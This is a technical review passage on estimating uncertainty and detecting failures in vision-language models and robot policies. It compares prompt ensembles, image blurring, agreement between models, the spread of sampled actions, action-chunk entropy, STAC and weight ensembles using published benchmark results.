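If changing the wording or the image changes the right answer, a good model's answer changes too, and this is wrongly counted as uncertainty. *VL-Uncertainty* (Zhang, Zhang and Zheng, 2024) therefore recommends blurring images instead of mirroring, rotating or cropping them. The paper treats blur as harmless because it doesn't add, remove or move objects. That is reasonable for a question about a chair, but blur can hide the narrow gap that shows a drawer is slightly open.

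Software can correct for some changes in meaning. For example, if it mirrors the image for a question about which side of the bowl the mug is on, it can swap "left" and "right" in the model's answer before comparing that answer with the others.

Fewer image changes are harmless for a vision-language-action model (VLA), because the right movement depends on where objects appear. Mirroring the image makes a mug appear on the other side of the robot, and shifting the image makes it seem closer or further away. Rewording the instruction avoids this problem because it doesn't change where the mug appears.

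### Rewording a robot's instruction

A prompt ensemble averages one model's confidence over several wordings of the same instruction. Zollo and Zemel introduced the method for VLAs that produce actions as tokens. They reason that some of the variation in a VLA's confidence comes from word choice, which has nothing to do with the difficulty of the task, and that averaging should cancel it out. The method has five steps:

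1. A language model writes several paraphrases of the instruction, for example by replacing "pick up" with "lift" or "grasp".
2. The software gives the VLA the current camera image with each paraphrase, and the VLA produces an action for each.
3. For each of these actions, the software averages the probabilities that the VLA gave to the tokens it chose. OpenVLA, for example, uses seven tokens, six for the arm's movement and one for the gripper.
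4. The software averages the results over all paraphrases.
5. The robot discards these actions and carries out the one that the VLA produces for the original instruction.

If there are r paraphrases and D action tokens, and pᵢ,d is the probability of the chosen token d under paraphrase i, then

Confidence = (1 / r) Σᵢ (1 / D) Σ_d pᵢ,d

Because of the last step, the robot behaves exactly as it would without the ensemble. Only the confidence estimate changes.

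Zollo and Zemel tested the method in the LIBERO simulation. Each task set has ten tasks with 50 starting arrangements each, for 500 attempts in total. GPT-4o-mini wrote 20 paraphrases of every instruction, and the researchers computed the confidence before the first movement. The last column of the table gives the Brier score p(1 − p) of a forecast that always equals the success rate p.

| VLA and task set | ECE, original wording | ECE, paraphrases | Brier, original wording | Brier, paraphrases | Brier, constant forecast |
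|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 0.088 | 0.053 | 0.150 | 0.145 | 0.142 |
| OpenVLA, Object | 0.060 | 0.036 | 0.108 | 0.105 | 0.106 |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 0.151 | 0.116 | 0.207 | 0.197 | 0.183 |
| NORA, Spatial | 0.099 | 0.092 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.095 |
| UniVLA, Spatial | 0.162 | 0.157 | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.027 |
| MolmoAct, Spatial | 0.113 | 0.114 | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.120 |

The prompt ensemble reduced OpenVLA's expected calibration error (ECE) by about 40% on two task sets and by 24% on the third. It made much less difference to the other three VLAs, and MolmoAct's ECE and Brier score got very slightly worse. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) improved in every case, including MolmoAct's, probably because averaging moderates the extreme confidences that NLL penalizes most.

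OpenVLA's Brier score improved by only 3 to 4%. The square of ECE₂ estimates how much of that score comes from miscalibration. On the Goal tasks, this part fell by 0.0115, while the whole score fell by 0.0091. The corresponding drops were 0.0066 and 0.0049 on Spatial, and 0.0025 and 0.0030 on Object. These are rough estimates because they depend on how the attempts are binned, but they suggest that the ensemble brought confidence closer to the success rate without separating successes from failures any better.

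Zollo and Zemel also tested two compressed versions of OpenVLA, which brought the total to 12 combinations of model and task set. The ensemble beat the constant forecast in three of the 12, by at most 0.001.

The improvement in OpenVLA's calibration doesn't seem to depend on a particular set of paraphrases. The researchers asked GPT-4o-mini for paraphrases in three different ways, two of which required it to keep the words "pick" and "place", and all three lowered OpenVLA's ECE and NLL on every task set. Calibration generally improved as the number of paraphrases rose from one to 20.

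One weakness of the method is that it ignores whether the paraphrases lead to the same action. Suppose the VLA assigns a probability of 0.9 to moving left under one wording and 0.9 to moving right under another. The average confidence is 0.9, although the direction depends entirely on the wording.

Paraphrasing the instruction often changes the action, but usually not by much. OpenVLA's first arm movement under a paraphrase exactly matched the one under the original instruction in 10% of comparisons on Goal, 13% on Spatial and 43% on Object. The average difference was between 0.02 and 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the gripper commands agreed more than 99% of the time. A score that included these differences might rank attempts better, but Zollo and Zemel didn't test one.

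These results come from simulated tasks on which developers had fine-tuned the VLAs. A real robot also has sensor noise, delays and worn parts, and its users may phrase requests in ways the training data didn't cover. The same averages may therefore not be reliable in a new kitchen.

### The prompt ensemble and a familiarity score

Huang and colleagues compared the prompt ensemble with their own method, VLAConf, on the same three LIBERO task sets. The VLA was OpenVLA-OFT, which succeeded in about 78% of attempts.

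VLAConf measures how familiar a situation is from the VLA's internal features, which are the numbers the VLA computes from the image and instruction before choosing an action. It combines these features with the robot's joint and gripper state and the number of steps taken so far. The researchers assign each moment of the successful training demonstrations a random list of 64 values, each +1 or −1, and train a small network to predict the list from these inputs. When a situation occurs n times with different lists, the best prediction is the average of those lists. The +1s and −1s partly cancel, so the prediction's mean squared value is about 1/n, compared with 1 for a situation that occurs once, and a small value indicates a familiar situation. VLAConf takes the average or maximum of this value over the attempt so far and converts it into a probability of success. It needs no action probabilities,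 so it also works with flow-matching VLAs.

The conversion uses Platt scaling, which fits two numbers, α and β, to the outcomes of past attempts. For a raw score s,

Probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(αs + β)))

Huang and colleagues rescaled the prompt ensemble's scores in this way too. "During" in the table refers to the halfway point of an attempt.

| Method | ECE before | Brier before | ECE during | Brier during | Time per query |
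|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt ensemble | 0.036 | 0.170 | 0.028 | 0.165 | 713 ms |
| VLAConf without the step number | 0.041 | 0.169 | 0.066 | 0.166 | 65 ms |
| VLAConf | 0.034 | 0.161 | 0.119 | 0.107 | 65 ms |

The prompt ensemble had the lowest ECE during execution, but its average Brier score was 0.165, barely better than the 0.167 from always predicting each task set's success rate. According to Huang and colleagues, the ensemble's scores were close together before rescaling, and rescaling put them close to the average success rate. If raw scores are only weakly related to outcomes, the best-fitting α is near zero, so every attempt gets almost the same probability. The researchers didn't report AUROC for this comparison, so the evidence that the ensemble separates successes from failures poorly comes from the Brier score and NLL.

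VLAConf's Brier score of 0.107 during execution looks much better, but the researchers' choice of halfway point may have lowered it. They treated a successful attempt as ending at the moment of success. If failed attempts run until the time limit, their halfway point comes later, and the step number alone can reveal the outcome. Without the step number, VLAConf's Brier score was 0.166, about the same as the prompt ensemble's. On the Goal tasks, the full method had a Brier score of only 0.007, which is surprisingly close to perfect when about 10% of attempts failed. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their halfway results are retrospective. A fairer test would compare all attempts the same number of seconds after the start.

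Before the first movement, when this problem can't arise, VLAConf's Brier score was 0.161, against 0.163 for a constant forecast on the same attempts. So neither method gave much information then about which attempts would fail.

Hardware that can process all the paraphrases at once would shorten the prompt ensemble's long delay per query, as Zollo and Zemel point out, but the computation would still be several times greater. A robot that updates its confidence several times a second would need such hardware.

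### Blurring the image

For VLMs that answer questions, Zhang and colleagues change both the image and the wording. They compare the method to asking a nearsighted person to identify an object with and without glasses. If the answer stays the same, the person is probably sure of it.

The VLM first gives its main answer at a temperature of 0.1. The software then makes five copies of the image with increasing blur, and a small language model rewords the question five times at increasing temperatures. The software pairs the images and rewordings in order, so the least blurred image goes with the rewording made at the lowest temperature. The VLM answers all five pairs at a temperature above 0.1. The software computes the semantic entropy of these five answers and flags the main answer as a likely error if the entropy exceeds 1.

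With five answers and natural logarithms, this threshold means that the software flags an answer only if no meaning has a majority. The entropy is 0.95 if three answers share one meaning and the other two differ from it and from each other, and 1.05 if the answers split two, two and one. The software can never flag the answer to a yes/no question, because at least three of the five answers will always agree. A robot that asks whether a drawer is closed would need a lower threshold.

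In the original tests, with ten VLMs and four benchmarks, the method correctly classified more answers as right or wrong than semantic entropy did in all 40 comparisons, by 0.2 to 20 percentage points. However, this measure depends on both how many answers a method flags as wrong and how well it ranks them. If most of a model's answers are wrong, a method that produces more disagreement, and so flags more answers, can score higher without ranking them any better.

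The results were also sensitive to the settings. The researchers varied these with one seven-billion-parameter model on MM-Vet, a benchmark with 218 questions:

| Method | Answers classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Plain semantic entropy | 72.5% |
| Rewording only | 74.3% |
| Blur only | 77.1% |
| Blur and rewording | 82.1% |
| Blur and rewording, with a maximum blur radius of 1.0 instead of 1.4 | 74.3% |
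| Blur and rewording, with a larger language model to reword the questions | 73.4% |

Other harmless image changes, such as adding noise or adjusting the brightness, gave between 71.6% and 74.3%, no better than rewording alone. Cropping and erasing parts of the image did worse, at 67.4% and 64.7%, as expected, since they can remove the answer. The table supports avoiding changes that alter the meaning, but it doesn't show that harmless image changes help in general. The 82.1% is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers compared settings on the same questions they used to report the result.

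VL-Uncertainty showed no consistent advantage over plain semantic entropy in a later study of twelve VLMs by Seifi and colleagues. With ten samples each, both methods had an average AUROC of 0.71 and needed 11 model runs per question. VL-Uncertainty was slightly worse on short answers (0.72 against 0.73) and on sentences (0.61 against 0.64), and slightly better on long answers (0.73 against 0.72). It had the highest AUROC of any method on LLaVA-Bench (0.75), but that benchmark has only 60 questions.

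This is stronger evidence than the original tests provide, because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold and the study used newer models and more samples. Kernel language entropy, which changes neither the question nor the image, did better than either method. For these models, comparing the answers more carefully helped more than perturbing the input.

Altered images may be more useful for checking whether the model relies on the image at all. VASE compares the meanings of answers to the original image with those of answers to a noisy copy, to distinguish what the model gets from the image and what it would assume anyway. If a model says "the drawer is closed" just as readily when noise hides the drawer, it is probably answering that way because most drawers are closed. In Seifi and colleagues' study, VASE had an average AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.68 for semantic entropy, both with five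 samples.

### Asking different models

A robot can ask several VLMs the same question instead of changing the question or the image. This could reveal errors that one model makes consistently. In Tan and colleagues' experiments with text-only models, a second model seldom repeated the first one's consistent errors. The benefit depends on how often different VLMs make the same errors.

Suppose two models each answer 20% of a robot's yes/no questions wrongly, and the robot acts only when they agree. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both are wrong is

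P(both wrong) = 0.2² + ρ × 0.2 × 0.8

| Correlation ρ | How often they agree | Error rate when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 6% |
| 0.53 | 85% | 15% |
| 0.67 | 89% | 16% |
| 1 | 100% | 20% |

If the errors are independent, agreement cuts the error rate from 20% to 6%. The two middle rows use measured correlations. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) measured them among 17 VLMs on VQAv2, a benchmark of questions about photographs. The average correlation was 0.67 for models from the same family, such as two versions of Qwen2.5-VL, and 0.53 for models from different families. At those levels, agreement reduces the example's error rate only to 15 or 16%.

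Adding more models helps less than their number suggests. For n models with the same pairwise correlation, a standard formula gives the equivalent number of independent ones:

Equivalent number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Five models with a correlation of 0.67 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent models. Using a related measure based on all the correlations, Bugaud estimates that the 17 VLMs were equivalent to 2.5 to 3.6 independent ones, depending on the benchmark.

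These correlations show whether models fail on the same questions, not whether they give the same wrong answers. If one model calls a mug a bowl and another calls it a jar, both are wrong, but the robot can still detect an error because they disagree. With yes/no questions, two wrong answers are always the same. The robot should therefore detect more errors by asking a second model "What is on the shelf?" than by asking it "Is the shelf empty?"

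Bugaud mainly wanted to know whether the models could produce better answers by voting, with more weight for more accurate models. On VQAv2, the vote was right 86.7% of the time, only 0.4 percentage points more than the best single model. It gained 3 points on TextVQA, which requires reading text in images, but fell 0.2 points below the best model on GQA, which tests reasoning about objects and their relations. The best model was right but outvoted on 1.5 to 6.5% of questions, depending on the benchmark. Eight models, one from each family, did almost as well as all 17 on VQAv2 and equally well on GQA, so if a robot uses several VLMs, they should come from different families.

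Another way to combine models is to use the most confident model's answer. Smith and Ferrie (2026), in *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?*, tested this with 24 groups of VLMs, 34 confidence measures and 20 datasets. Some groups of different models beat their best member and others did worse, depending on the dataset, the prompt and the models.

For one pair of models, the benefit of choosing between their answers by confidence depended on the confidence measure. On the MMMU benchmark, a GLM model scored 62.5% and a Qwen model 67.7%. Choosing between their answers with one version of P(true), the probability a model gives to its own answer being true, raised accuracy to 70.7%. Another version gave 62.4%, about the same as always using the weaker model. Confidence scores from different models may not be on the same scale, so if one model gives high scores to everything,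 its answer can be chosen even when it is wrong.

Smith and Ferrie therefore recommend starting with several answers from one strong model. The scores are then on the same scale, and a poor choice still yields an answer from a good model. In their tests, choosing among three answers from a Qwen model raised its accuracy on visual maths problems from about 82% to 84%.

Their recommendation is about choosing good answers and may not apply when a robot needs a warning that its answer is wrong. Three answers from one model can all contain the same systematic mistake, which a weaker model from another family might not make. A robot could keep the stronger model's answer and treat disagreement from the weaker one as a reason to look again. Neither Bugaud nor Smith and Ferrie tested this on a robot's questions, and the high error correlations suggest that many mistakes would still go unnoticed.

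## Measuring the spread of sampled actions

Movements sampled from a robot policy almost never match exactly, unlike sampled answers to a question such as "Is the drawer closed?", because each movement is a list of continuous numbers. Spread scores therefore measure how far apart the movements are instead of counting how many agree.

### From random noise to a movement

Policies based on diffusion or flow matching produce an action chunk, a sequence of H future actions. Each action has D numbers, often three for the gripper's position, three for its rotation and one for how far it opens. A flow-matching policy generates a chunk in three steps:

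1. The software fills a table of H × D cells with random numbers from a normal distribution.
2. A network takes this table, the camera image and the instruction, and computes a velocity v, which gives the direction and speed at which each number should change.
3. The software changes the numbers slightly in that direction, then repeats steps 2 and 3 until the noise has become a chunk.

If s runs from 0 (noise) to 1 (finished chunk) in steps of size δ, each update is

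A(s + δ) = A(s) + δ × v(A(s), s, image, instruction)

In flow matching, all the randomness comes from the initial noise. Diffusion policies work similarly but usually add a little more noise at each step.

Suppose demonstrators moved the gripper 2 cm to the left in half of the demonstrations and 2 cm to the right in the other half. Given the same image and instruction each time, a well-trained flow will carry some random starting points to −2 cm (left) and others to +2 cm (right). Ten starting points will then give about five movements in each direction.

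### Calculating the spread

Cui, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Where It Matters*, calculate a spread score as follows:

1. The policy generates K chunks from independent random starts. It processes the image and instruction only once and repeats only the generation of actions.
2. The software keeps the first h actions, which the robot will execute before it plans again, and only the numbers for the gripper's position.
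3. For each action and each direction of movement, it computes the standard deviation across the K chunks.
4. It averages these standard deviations.

For D position numbers per action, the score is

Spread = (1 / hD) Σⱼ Σ_d √[ Σₖ (Aₖ,ⱼ,d − mean over k)² / (K − 1) ]

For example, suppose four sampled chunks each contain two actions, and movement is measured in one direction. The first action moves the gripper sideways by 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 and 1.0 cm in the four chunks, and the second by 1.0, 1.4, 0.6 and 1.0 cm. Both means are 1.0 cm. The standard deviations are √(0.08 / 3) ≈ 0.16 cm and √(0.32 / 3) ≈ 0.33 cm, so the spread, which is their average, is about 0.24 cm.

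### Two good grasps and one bad one

A robot can succeed even when the spread is large. Suppose it can grasp a cup equally well from the left or the right, and its four chunks move the gripper by −2, −2, 2 and 2 cm. The spread is 2.31 cm, but every plan succeeds. This uncertainty is aleatoric because it comes from having two equally good actions, so more demonstrations wouldn't remove it.

A small spread doesn't mean the robot will succeed, either. Suppose developers trained another policy only on cups with the handle on the right, and this cup's handle is on the left. The chunks move the gripper by 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1 cm, with a spread of only 0.08 cm. The gripper closes on the smooth side and the cup slips out every time. The problem is epistemic, because demonstrations with other cups could teach the policy the right grasp. The spread doesn't reveal this problem because all the samples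 come from the same weights, which have learned the wrong grasp.

Unfamiliar scenes can also make a policy's sampled plans vary widely, and a large spread is then a warning. But the spread can be just as large when the policy has several good plans, so its size alone doesn't show whether any of the plans is good.

### Action-chunk entropy

Action-chunk entropy (ACE) tries to separate these two cases by measuring how the plans are grouped instead of how far apart they are. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, compute it in four steps:

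1. The policy generates a batch of chunks (between 30 and 256 in their experiments), and the software converts them to gripper positions.
2. For each future action, the software divides the space that the samples occupy into cells. The cell size is a fixed fraction of the range of movement in earlier successful attempts.
3. It finds the share p of samples in each cell and computes the entropy, −Σ p log₂ p.
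4. It adds up the entropies of all H actions.

Handling each future action separately keeps the number of cells manageable. A single set of cells for whole chunks would need far more samples.

The table compares the two policies above with a third whose plans are scattered, so some push the gripper into the cup. The cells are 1 cm wide, and the entropy is for one action.

| Policy | Sideways movement in four plans (cm) | Spread (cm) | Entropy (bits) |
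|---|---|---|---|
| Two good grasps | −2, −2, 2, 2 | 2.31 | 1 |
| Scattered plans | −2, −0.7, 0.7, 2 | 1.73 | 2 |
| One wrong grasp | 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1 | 0.08 | 0 |

The spread is larger for the two good grasps than for the scattered plans, when it should be smaller. ACE corrects this order, but it still gives the wrong grasp the lowest score of the three.

### Comparing successive plans

Statistical temporal action consistency (STAC) measures how much a policy's plans change from one moment to the next. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) introduced it to detect erratic behaviour, such as a robot that keeps switching between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right.

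A policy might plan 16 actions, execute eight and then plan 16 more. The last eight actions of the old plan and the first eight of the new one cover the same moments. The software draws a batch of plans each time and computes a statistical distance between the two batches over this overlap. It compares batches because two single plans could differ by chance. STAC is the sum of these distances so far:

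STAC = Σ distance(old plans for the overlap, new plans for the overlap)

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) justifies the method by arguing that a policy's implicit predictions of what will happen next should be accurate in familiar conditions, so its new plans should resemble its old ones. Large distances between old and new plans suggest that something unexpected has happened.

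However, STAC can also rise when a robot makes a harmless choice. For example, before a robot moves towards a cup, half of its sampled plans go left and half go right. Once it has moved left, all of them go left. The distance between the two batches of plans is large, so STAC rises.

Römer and Kobras's team compared STAC with ACE on five tasks, using policies trained for one task each. The table gives the balanced accuracy of each score.

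| Task | Setting | STAC | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | Simulation | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Stacking blocks | Simulation | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | Simulation | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Folding a rope into a pretzel | Real robot | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Pushing a chair | Real robot | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Average | | 0.68 | 0.74 |

ACE also gave earlier warnings. In the failures it detected, the alarm came after an average of 25% of the time limit, compared with 42% for STAC. The results for the real robots are less certain because each comes from only 20 test attempts.

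Agia and colleagues reported a balanced accuracy above 0.90 for STAC on the T-shaped block. The later comparison used the same recordings but added up the distances over a recent window instead of the whole attempt. A running total grows with time, and failed attempts usually last longer than successful ones. Part of STAC's original advantage may therefore have come from detecting that an attempt was taking too long.

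Plain variance of the sampled actions did worse than STAC in the original tests. When two simulated robots had to close a box, variance detected only 26% of failures and STAC detected 99%. But STAC detected only 44% on tasks where policies mostly failed consistently, for instance by confidently putting an object in the wrong place. These failures resemble the wrong grasp because there is little disagreement to measure.

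Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) note in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* that the entropy of one model's actions mixes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. They found that ACE tracked success rates less well than disagreement between several sets of weights did.

### Why sampling plans doesn't sample outcomes

A real robot can generate 20 plans from one camera image because this only takes computation, but it can try only one of them from that exact situation. If it tries a grasp and the cup falls, it can't restore the kitchen to exactly its earlier state and try another, as a simulator can.

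The probability of success depends on both the plans and their results:

P(success) = Σ P(plan) × P(success | plan)

Sampling estimates only P(plan), the probability that the policy will choose each plan. The overall probability of success also depends on each plan's chance of succeeding. It is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 when the policy splits evenly between two good grasps, and 1 × 0 = 0 when it always chooses the wrong grasp. The spread of sampled actions doesn't measure a plan's chance of success, so it can't distinguish a policy that consistently chooses a good plan from one that consistently chooses a bad plan.

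Records of past attempts can show whether failed attempts tend to have a larger spread. Agia and colleagues set STAC's alarm threshold using successful attempts only. This limits false alarms under the same conditions but can't guarantee that the alarm will catch any particular share of failures.

### Human ratings of 908 successful attempts

In *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots*, Valle, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested whether uncertainty scores reflect how well a robot performs a task. They ran three VLAs (OpenVLA, π₀ and SpatialVLA) on four simulated tasks with 500 scenes each. Two engineers watched the 908 successful attempts and rated each as high, medium or low quality, and a third settled disagreements. A low-quality success might involve several drops or collisions.

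Execution variability, one of the eight uncertainty scores, measures spread. It is the average standard deviation of the action numbers across four runs of the model on the same input. The researchers averaged this score over each attempt and calculated its rank correlation with the ratings. A positive correlation means that clumsier attempts had more spread.

In six of the 12 combinations of model and task, the four outputs were always identical, so there was no correlation to calculate. This can happen when a model always picks its most probable action token, which makes the spread zero however hard the scene is.

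For π₀, which generates continuous actions, the correlation was 0.36 for picking up an object, 0.20 for moving one object near another, −0.08 for putting an object inside another and 0.68 for putting one on top of another. The paper's text treats only the first as statistically significant, but 0.68 over 93 attempts would be significant too. For SpatialVLA, both available correlations were negative.

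Scores for jerky commands did better. They measure how abruptly successive actions change, for example

Change in velocity = |aₜ − 2aₜ₋₁ + aₜ₋₂|

This score and a similar one for changes in acceleration correlated moderately to strongly with the ratings in eight of the 12 combinations. Both use only the actions the robot executes, so they don't measure disagreement between samples.

Because the rated attempts all succeeded, these correlations can't show whether a score predicts failure. A score could identify clumsy successes and still miss every confident failure. The paper does compare each quality group with the failed attempts separately. For π₀, combining the groups in proportion to their size gives the following AUROCs for the spread score:

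| Task | High-quality successes against failures | All successes against failures |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up an object | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Moving one object near another | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Putting an object inside another | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Putting an object on top of another | 0.76 | 0.59 |

In two tasks, failures usually had more spread than the best successes. But clumsy successes often had as much spread as failures, so across all attempts the score was close to chance at separating failures from successes in two tasks and only modestly better in the others. Averaging over a whole attempt may also have hidden brief increases in spread before a failure.

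The scores for jerky commands have a different weakness. Some robots failed by never moving, perhaps because the model hadn't located the object. Their commands were perfectly smooth, so these failures looked confident. A check for minimal movement could catch such failures.

Measuring execution variability was also slow, adding 1.1 to 2.9 seconds to each decision, about three to four times the normal inference time. The researchers ran several complete copies of each model, so a method that processes the image once and repeats only the action generation should be faster.

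### Looking closer and replanning

A robot can also use spread to decide when to gather more information, and this use doesn't require a calibrated probability of failure. When the spread is large, Cui and colleagues' system, AtVLA, finds the part of the image that most influenced the planned actions, crops it, processes it at higher resolution and generates a new plan. When the spread is small, the robot executes the average of its sampled plans. Averaging would be dangerous with a large spread, because the average of a plan to grasp a cup from the left and a plan to grasp it from the right would send the gripper straight into the cup.

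AtVLA takes a closer look in about 30% of its planning steps and needs 1.4 to 1.6 times the computation of π₀, the VLA it builds on. It raised the average success rate on the simulated LIBERO tasks from 94.2% to 98.4%. Much of this gain came from another change, extra "register" tokens that help the model track object positions, which alone raised the average to 97.2%. On a real block-stacking task, the success rate was 55% for π₀, 65% with the registers and 80% with the full system. These rates alone don't show whether the spread identifies the best moments to look closer.

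Other systems use uncertainty to decide how many planned actions to execute before planning again. Adaptive action chunking (AAC) samples 20 chunks, estimates the entropy of each future action and stops before the point where the average entropy rises most sharply. Ben-Ami, Netzer and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty*, get a similar profile from a single chunk. Their method, DUAC, examines the flow shortly before the chunk is finished, at s = 0.9. It estimates whether slightly different unfinished chunks would converge on the same action or stay apart. For an action with D numbers,

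Uncertainty = ((1 − s)² / s) × [D + (1 − s) × divergence of v]

The divergence is the sum of the rates at which each velocity component changes with the corresponding number in the action chunk. At s = 0.9, if all nearby chunks converge on one action, the divergence is −10D and the uncertainty is zero. If the distances between them stay the same, the divergence is zero and the uncertainty is about 0.011D.

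Ben-Ami and colleagues used the VLA π₀.₅ to compare the methods on LIBERO tasks with shifted objects and on simulated kitchen tasks. The fixed method executed ten actions at a time on the LIBERO tasks and 25 on the kitchen tasks.

| Method | Success, shifted objects | Time to generate a chunk | Success, kitchen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of actions | 47.2% | 68 ms | 51.8% |
| AAC, 20 samples | 48.7% | 583 ms | 47.1% |
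| DUAC, one sample | 49.2% | 204 ms | 52.3% |

The gains in success are small, and on the kitchen tasks AAC did worse than the fixed method. DUAC's clearer advantage over AAC is speed, although it still takes three times as long as generating a chunk without an uncertainty estimate.

*SCALE* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) avoids repeated sampling in VLAs that produce action tokens. It estimates uncertainty from the token probabilities in a single pass, then broadens the model's visual attention and raises the sampling temperature when uncertainty is high. This measures uncertainty about individual tokens, not the spread of complete plans.

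DUAC also handles tasks with several good plans better than AAC does. In one LIBERO task, the robot must put two moka pots on a stove and can start with either. AAC's entropy was much higher on this task than on others, while DUAC's score changed little, because DUAC measures uncertainty around the chosen plan and largely ignores differences between plans. Both methods succeeded in 75% of attempts, but DUAC made 14.7% fewer planning decisions. Like the other scores, DUAC should have difficulty detecting an error when the model settles on a single wrong grasp, because nearby chunks would all converge on that grasp.

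## Comparing several sets of weights: ensembles and Bayesian approximations

Repeated sampling can't reveal that a policy always chooses the wrong grasp, because every sample comes from the same weights. If developers trained the same model again, they might get different weights that fit the demonstrations equally well but move the gripper to a different place when a cup's handle is on the left. Disagreement between such models suggests that the demonstrations don't determine which movement is right.

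### Averaging over all the weights the data allow

In Bayesian statistics, training data D don't single out one set of weights θ. They give every possible set a probability p(θ | D), called the posterior, which is high for weights that fit the data and were plausible beforehand. The ideal prediction of an output y from an input x averages over all of them:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

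This is the posterior predictive distribution. The integral is intractable for a large network, so practical methods average the predictions of M sets of weights, called members:

p(y | x, D) ≈ (1 / M) Σₘ p(y | x, θₘ)

The entropy of this average has two parts:

Entropy of the average = average entropy of the members + mutual information

The first part is aleatoric uncertainty, which remains even if one knows the right weights. Mutual information is the epistemic part and measures how much the members disagree. It is zero if they all give the same probabilities.

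Suppose two VLMs estimate the probability that a robot has put a mug on a shelf. For one recording their estimates are 0.95 and 0.15, and for another both are 0.55. The table gives the entropies in bits.

| Members' probabilities | Average | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| 0.55 and 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |

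In the first recording, the mug may be hanging over the edge of the shelf, and the training data may never have shown whether that counts as success. More labelled recordings could settle this. In the second, the robot's arm may be hiding the mug, so a view from another camera would help more than extra labelled recordings.

Resampling one model can't distinguish these cases. If a single judge has learned to output the average, about 55% of its answers will be "success" in both recordings, however many the robot draws. If the robot has only the first member of the disagreeing pair, 95% of the answers will be "success", and those answers don't show that an equally well-trained judge would give a probability of 15%. The software needs each member's probability to separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

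The ensemble's estimate of success is 0.55 in both recordings, so a robot that only needs a probability should use the average. The mutual information helps a robot that must also decide whether to collect training data or look again.

### Five ways to obtain the members

| Method | What varies | Extra training | Extra computation per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent ensemble | Starting weights and order of the data | A full training run per member | A full model run per member |
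| Fine-tuned copies of one base model | Order of the fine-tuning data | A fine-tuning run per member | A full model run per member |
| Dropout during use | Which internal values are set to zero | None if the model was trained with dropout | A run per sample, or only the last layer |
| Laplace approximation | Weights drawn from a normal distribution around the trained ones | None, but a calculation over the training data | A run per draw, or only the last layer |
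| Weight perturbation | Random noise added to the trained weights | None | A full model run per member |

Independently trained ensembles can come closest to sampling weights from the posterior, because separate training runs can end at very different weights. But a handful of runs isn't a random sample from the posterior. Keller and colleagues cite evidence that ensemble members often converge to similar functions, which makes them agree too much. Repeating the whole pretraining of a vision-language-action model is also too expensive for most developers.

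Römer and colleagues fine-tuned one pretrained policy several times on the same demonstrations, in a different random order each time. When Keller and colleagues repeated the experiment, fine-tuning a second copy of SmolVLA took about four GPU-hours, plus 35 minutes each time the policy received new demonstrations.

Low-rank adapters reduce the storage needed for each ensemble member. The members share the base model's fixed weights, and each member's adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix. For a matrix with 2,048 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 8 stores 32,768 numbers instead of 4.2 million. But each adapter changes the calculation throughout the network, so the model still has to run once per member.

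Copies fine-tuned from one base model share the gaps in what it can detect. Suppose the base model's vision component computes almost the same features for a table with a drinking glass on it as for an empty table. Fine-tuning on demonstrations without glasses provides no training signal to correct this. All the copies may then plan to move the arm through the glass, and their agreement will look like confidence. Training from scratch would help only if the separate runs learned different visual features. Even exact Bayesian inference can't reveal a mistake that appears consistently in the training data, because all the weights that fit the data will repeat it.

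Dropout sets a random share of a network's internal values to zero during training. Leaving it on afterwards gives a slightly different network on every run, with little extra training. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee and Har, 2026) notes that this doesn't transfer directly to VLAs pretrained without dropout. *RewardUQ*, a study of models that score text answers, describes a version that needs less computation: it applies dropout only just before the last layer, so most of the network runs once. With both versions, the amount of variation depends heavily on the chosen dropout rate and may not shrink as it should when the model receives more data.

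The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a normal distribution centred on the trained weights θ̂:

p(θ | D) ≈ Normal(θ̂, H⁻¹)

The matrix H describes how sharply the training loss curves upwards as the weights move away from θ̂. A single weight with a curvature of 100 has a standard deviation of 1/√100 = 0.1. With a curvature of 4, the data constrain the weight less, and the standard deviation is 0.5. The approximation covers only weights near θ̂, so it misses very different weights that fit the data equally well.

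For SmolVLA's 550 million weights, H would have about 3 × 10¹⁷ entries. Römer and colleagues applied the method only to the last layer and ignored interactions between weights. Even this took about five hours per round of training, compared with 30 minutes to update a second ensemble member. The two-member ensemble's uncertainty scores also tracked success rates much better over the first five rounds. This is plausible because a last-layer approximation can't capture uncertainty that arises earlier in the network, such as whether the image contains a glass.

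### Adding noise to the weights

Weight perturbation, the crudest of the five approximations, adds random noise to the trained weights without checking whether the changed weights still fit the training data. A large disagreement between the resulting outputs may therefore mean that the calculation is sensitive to noise rather than that the robot lacks relevant training.

Lee and Har tested the method on the VLA π₀.₅. They changed selected weight matrices W in its vision-language part to

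W′ = W + (σ / √n) P Qᵀ

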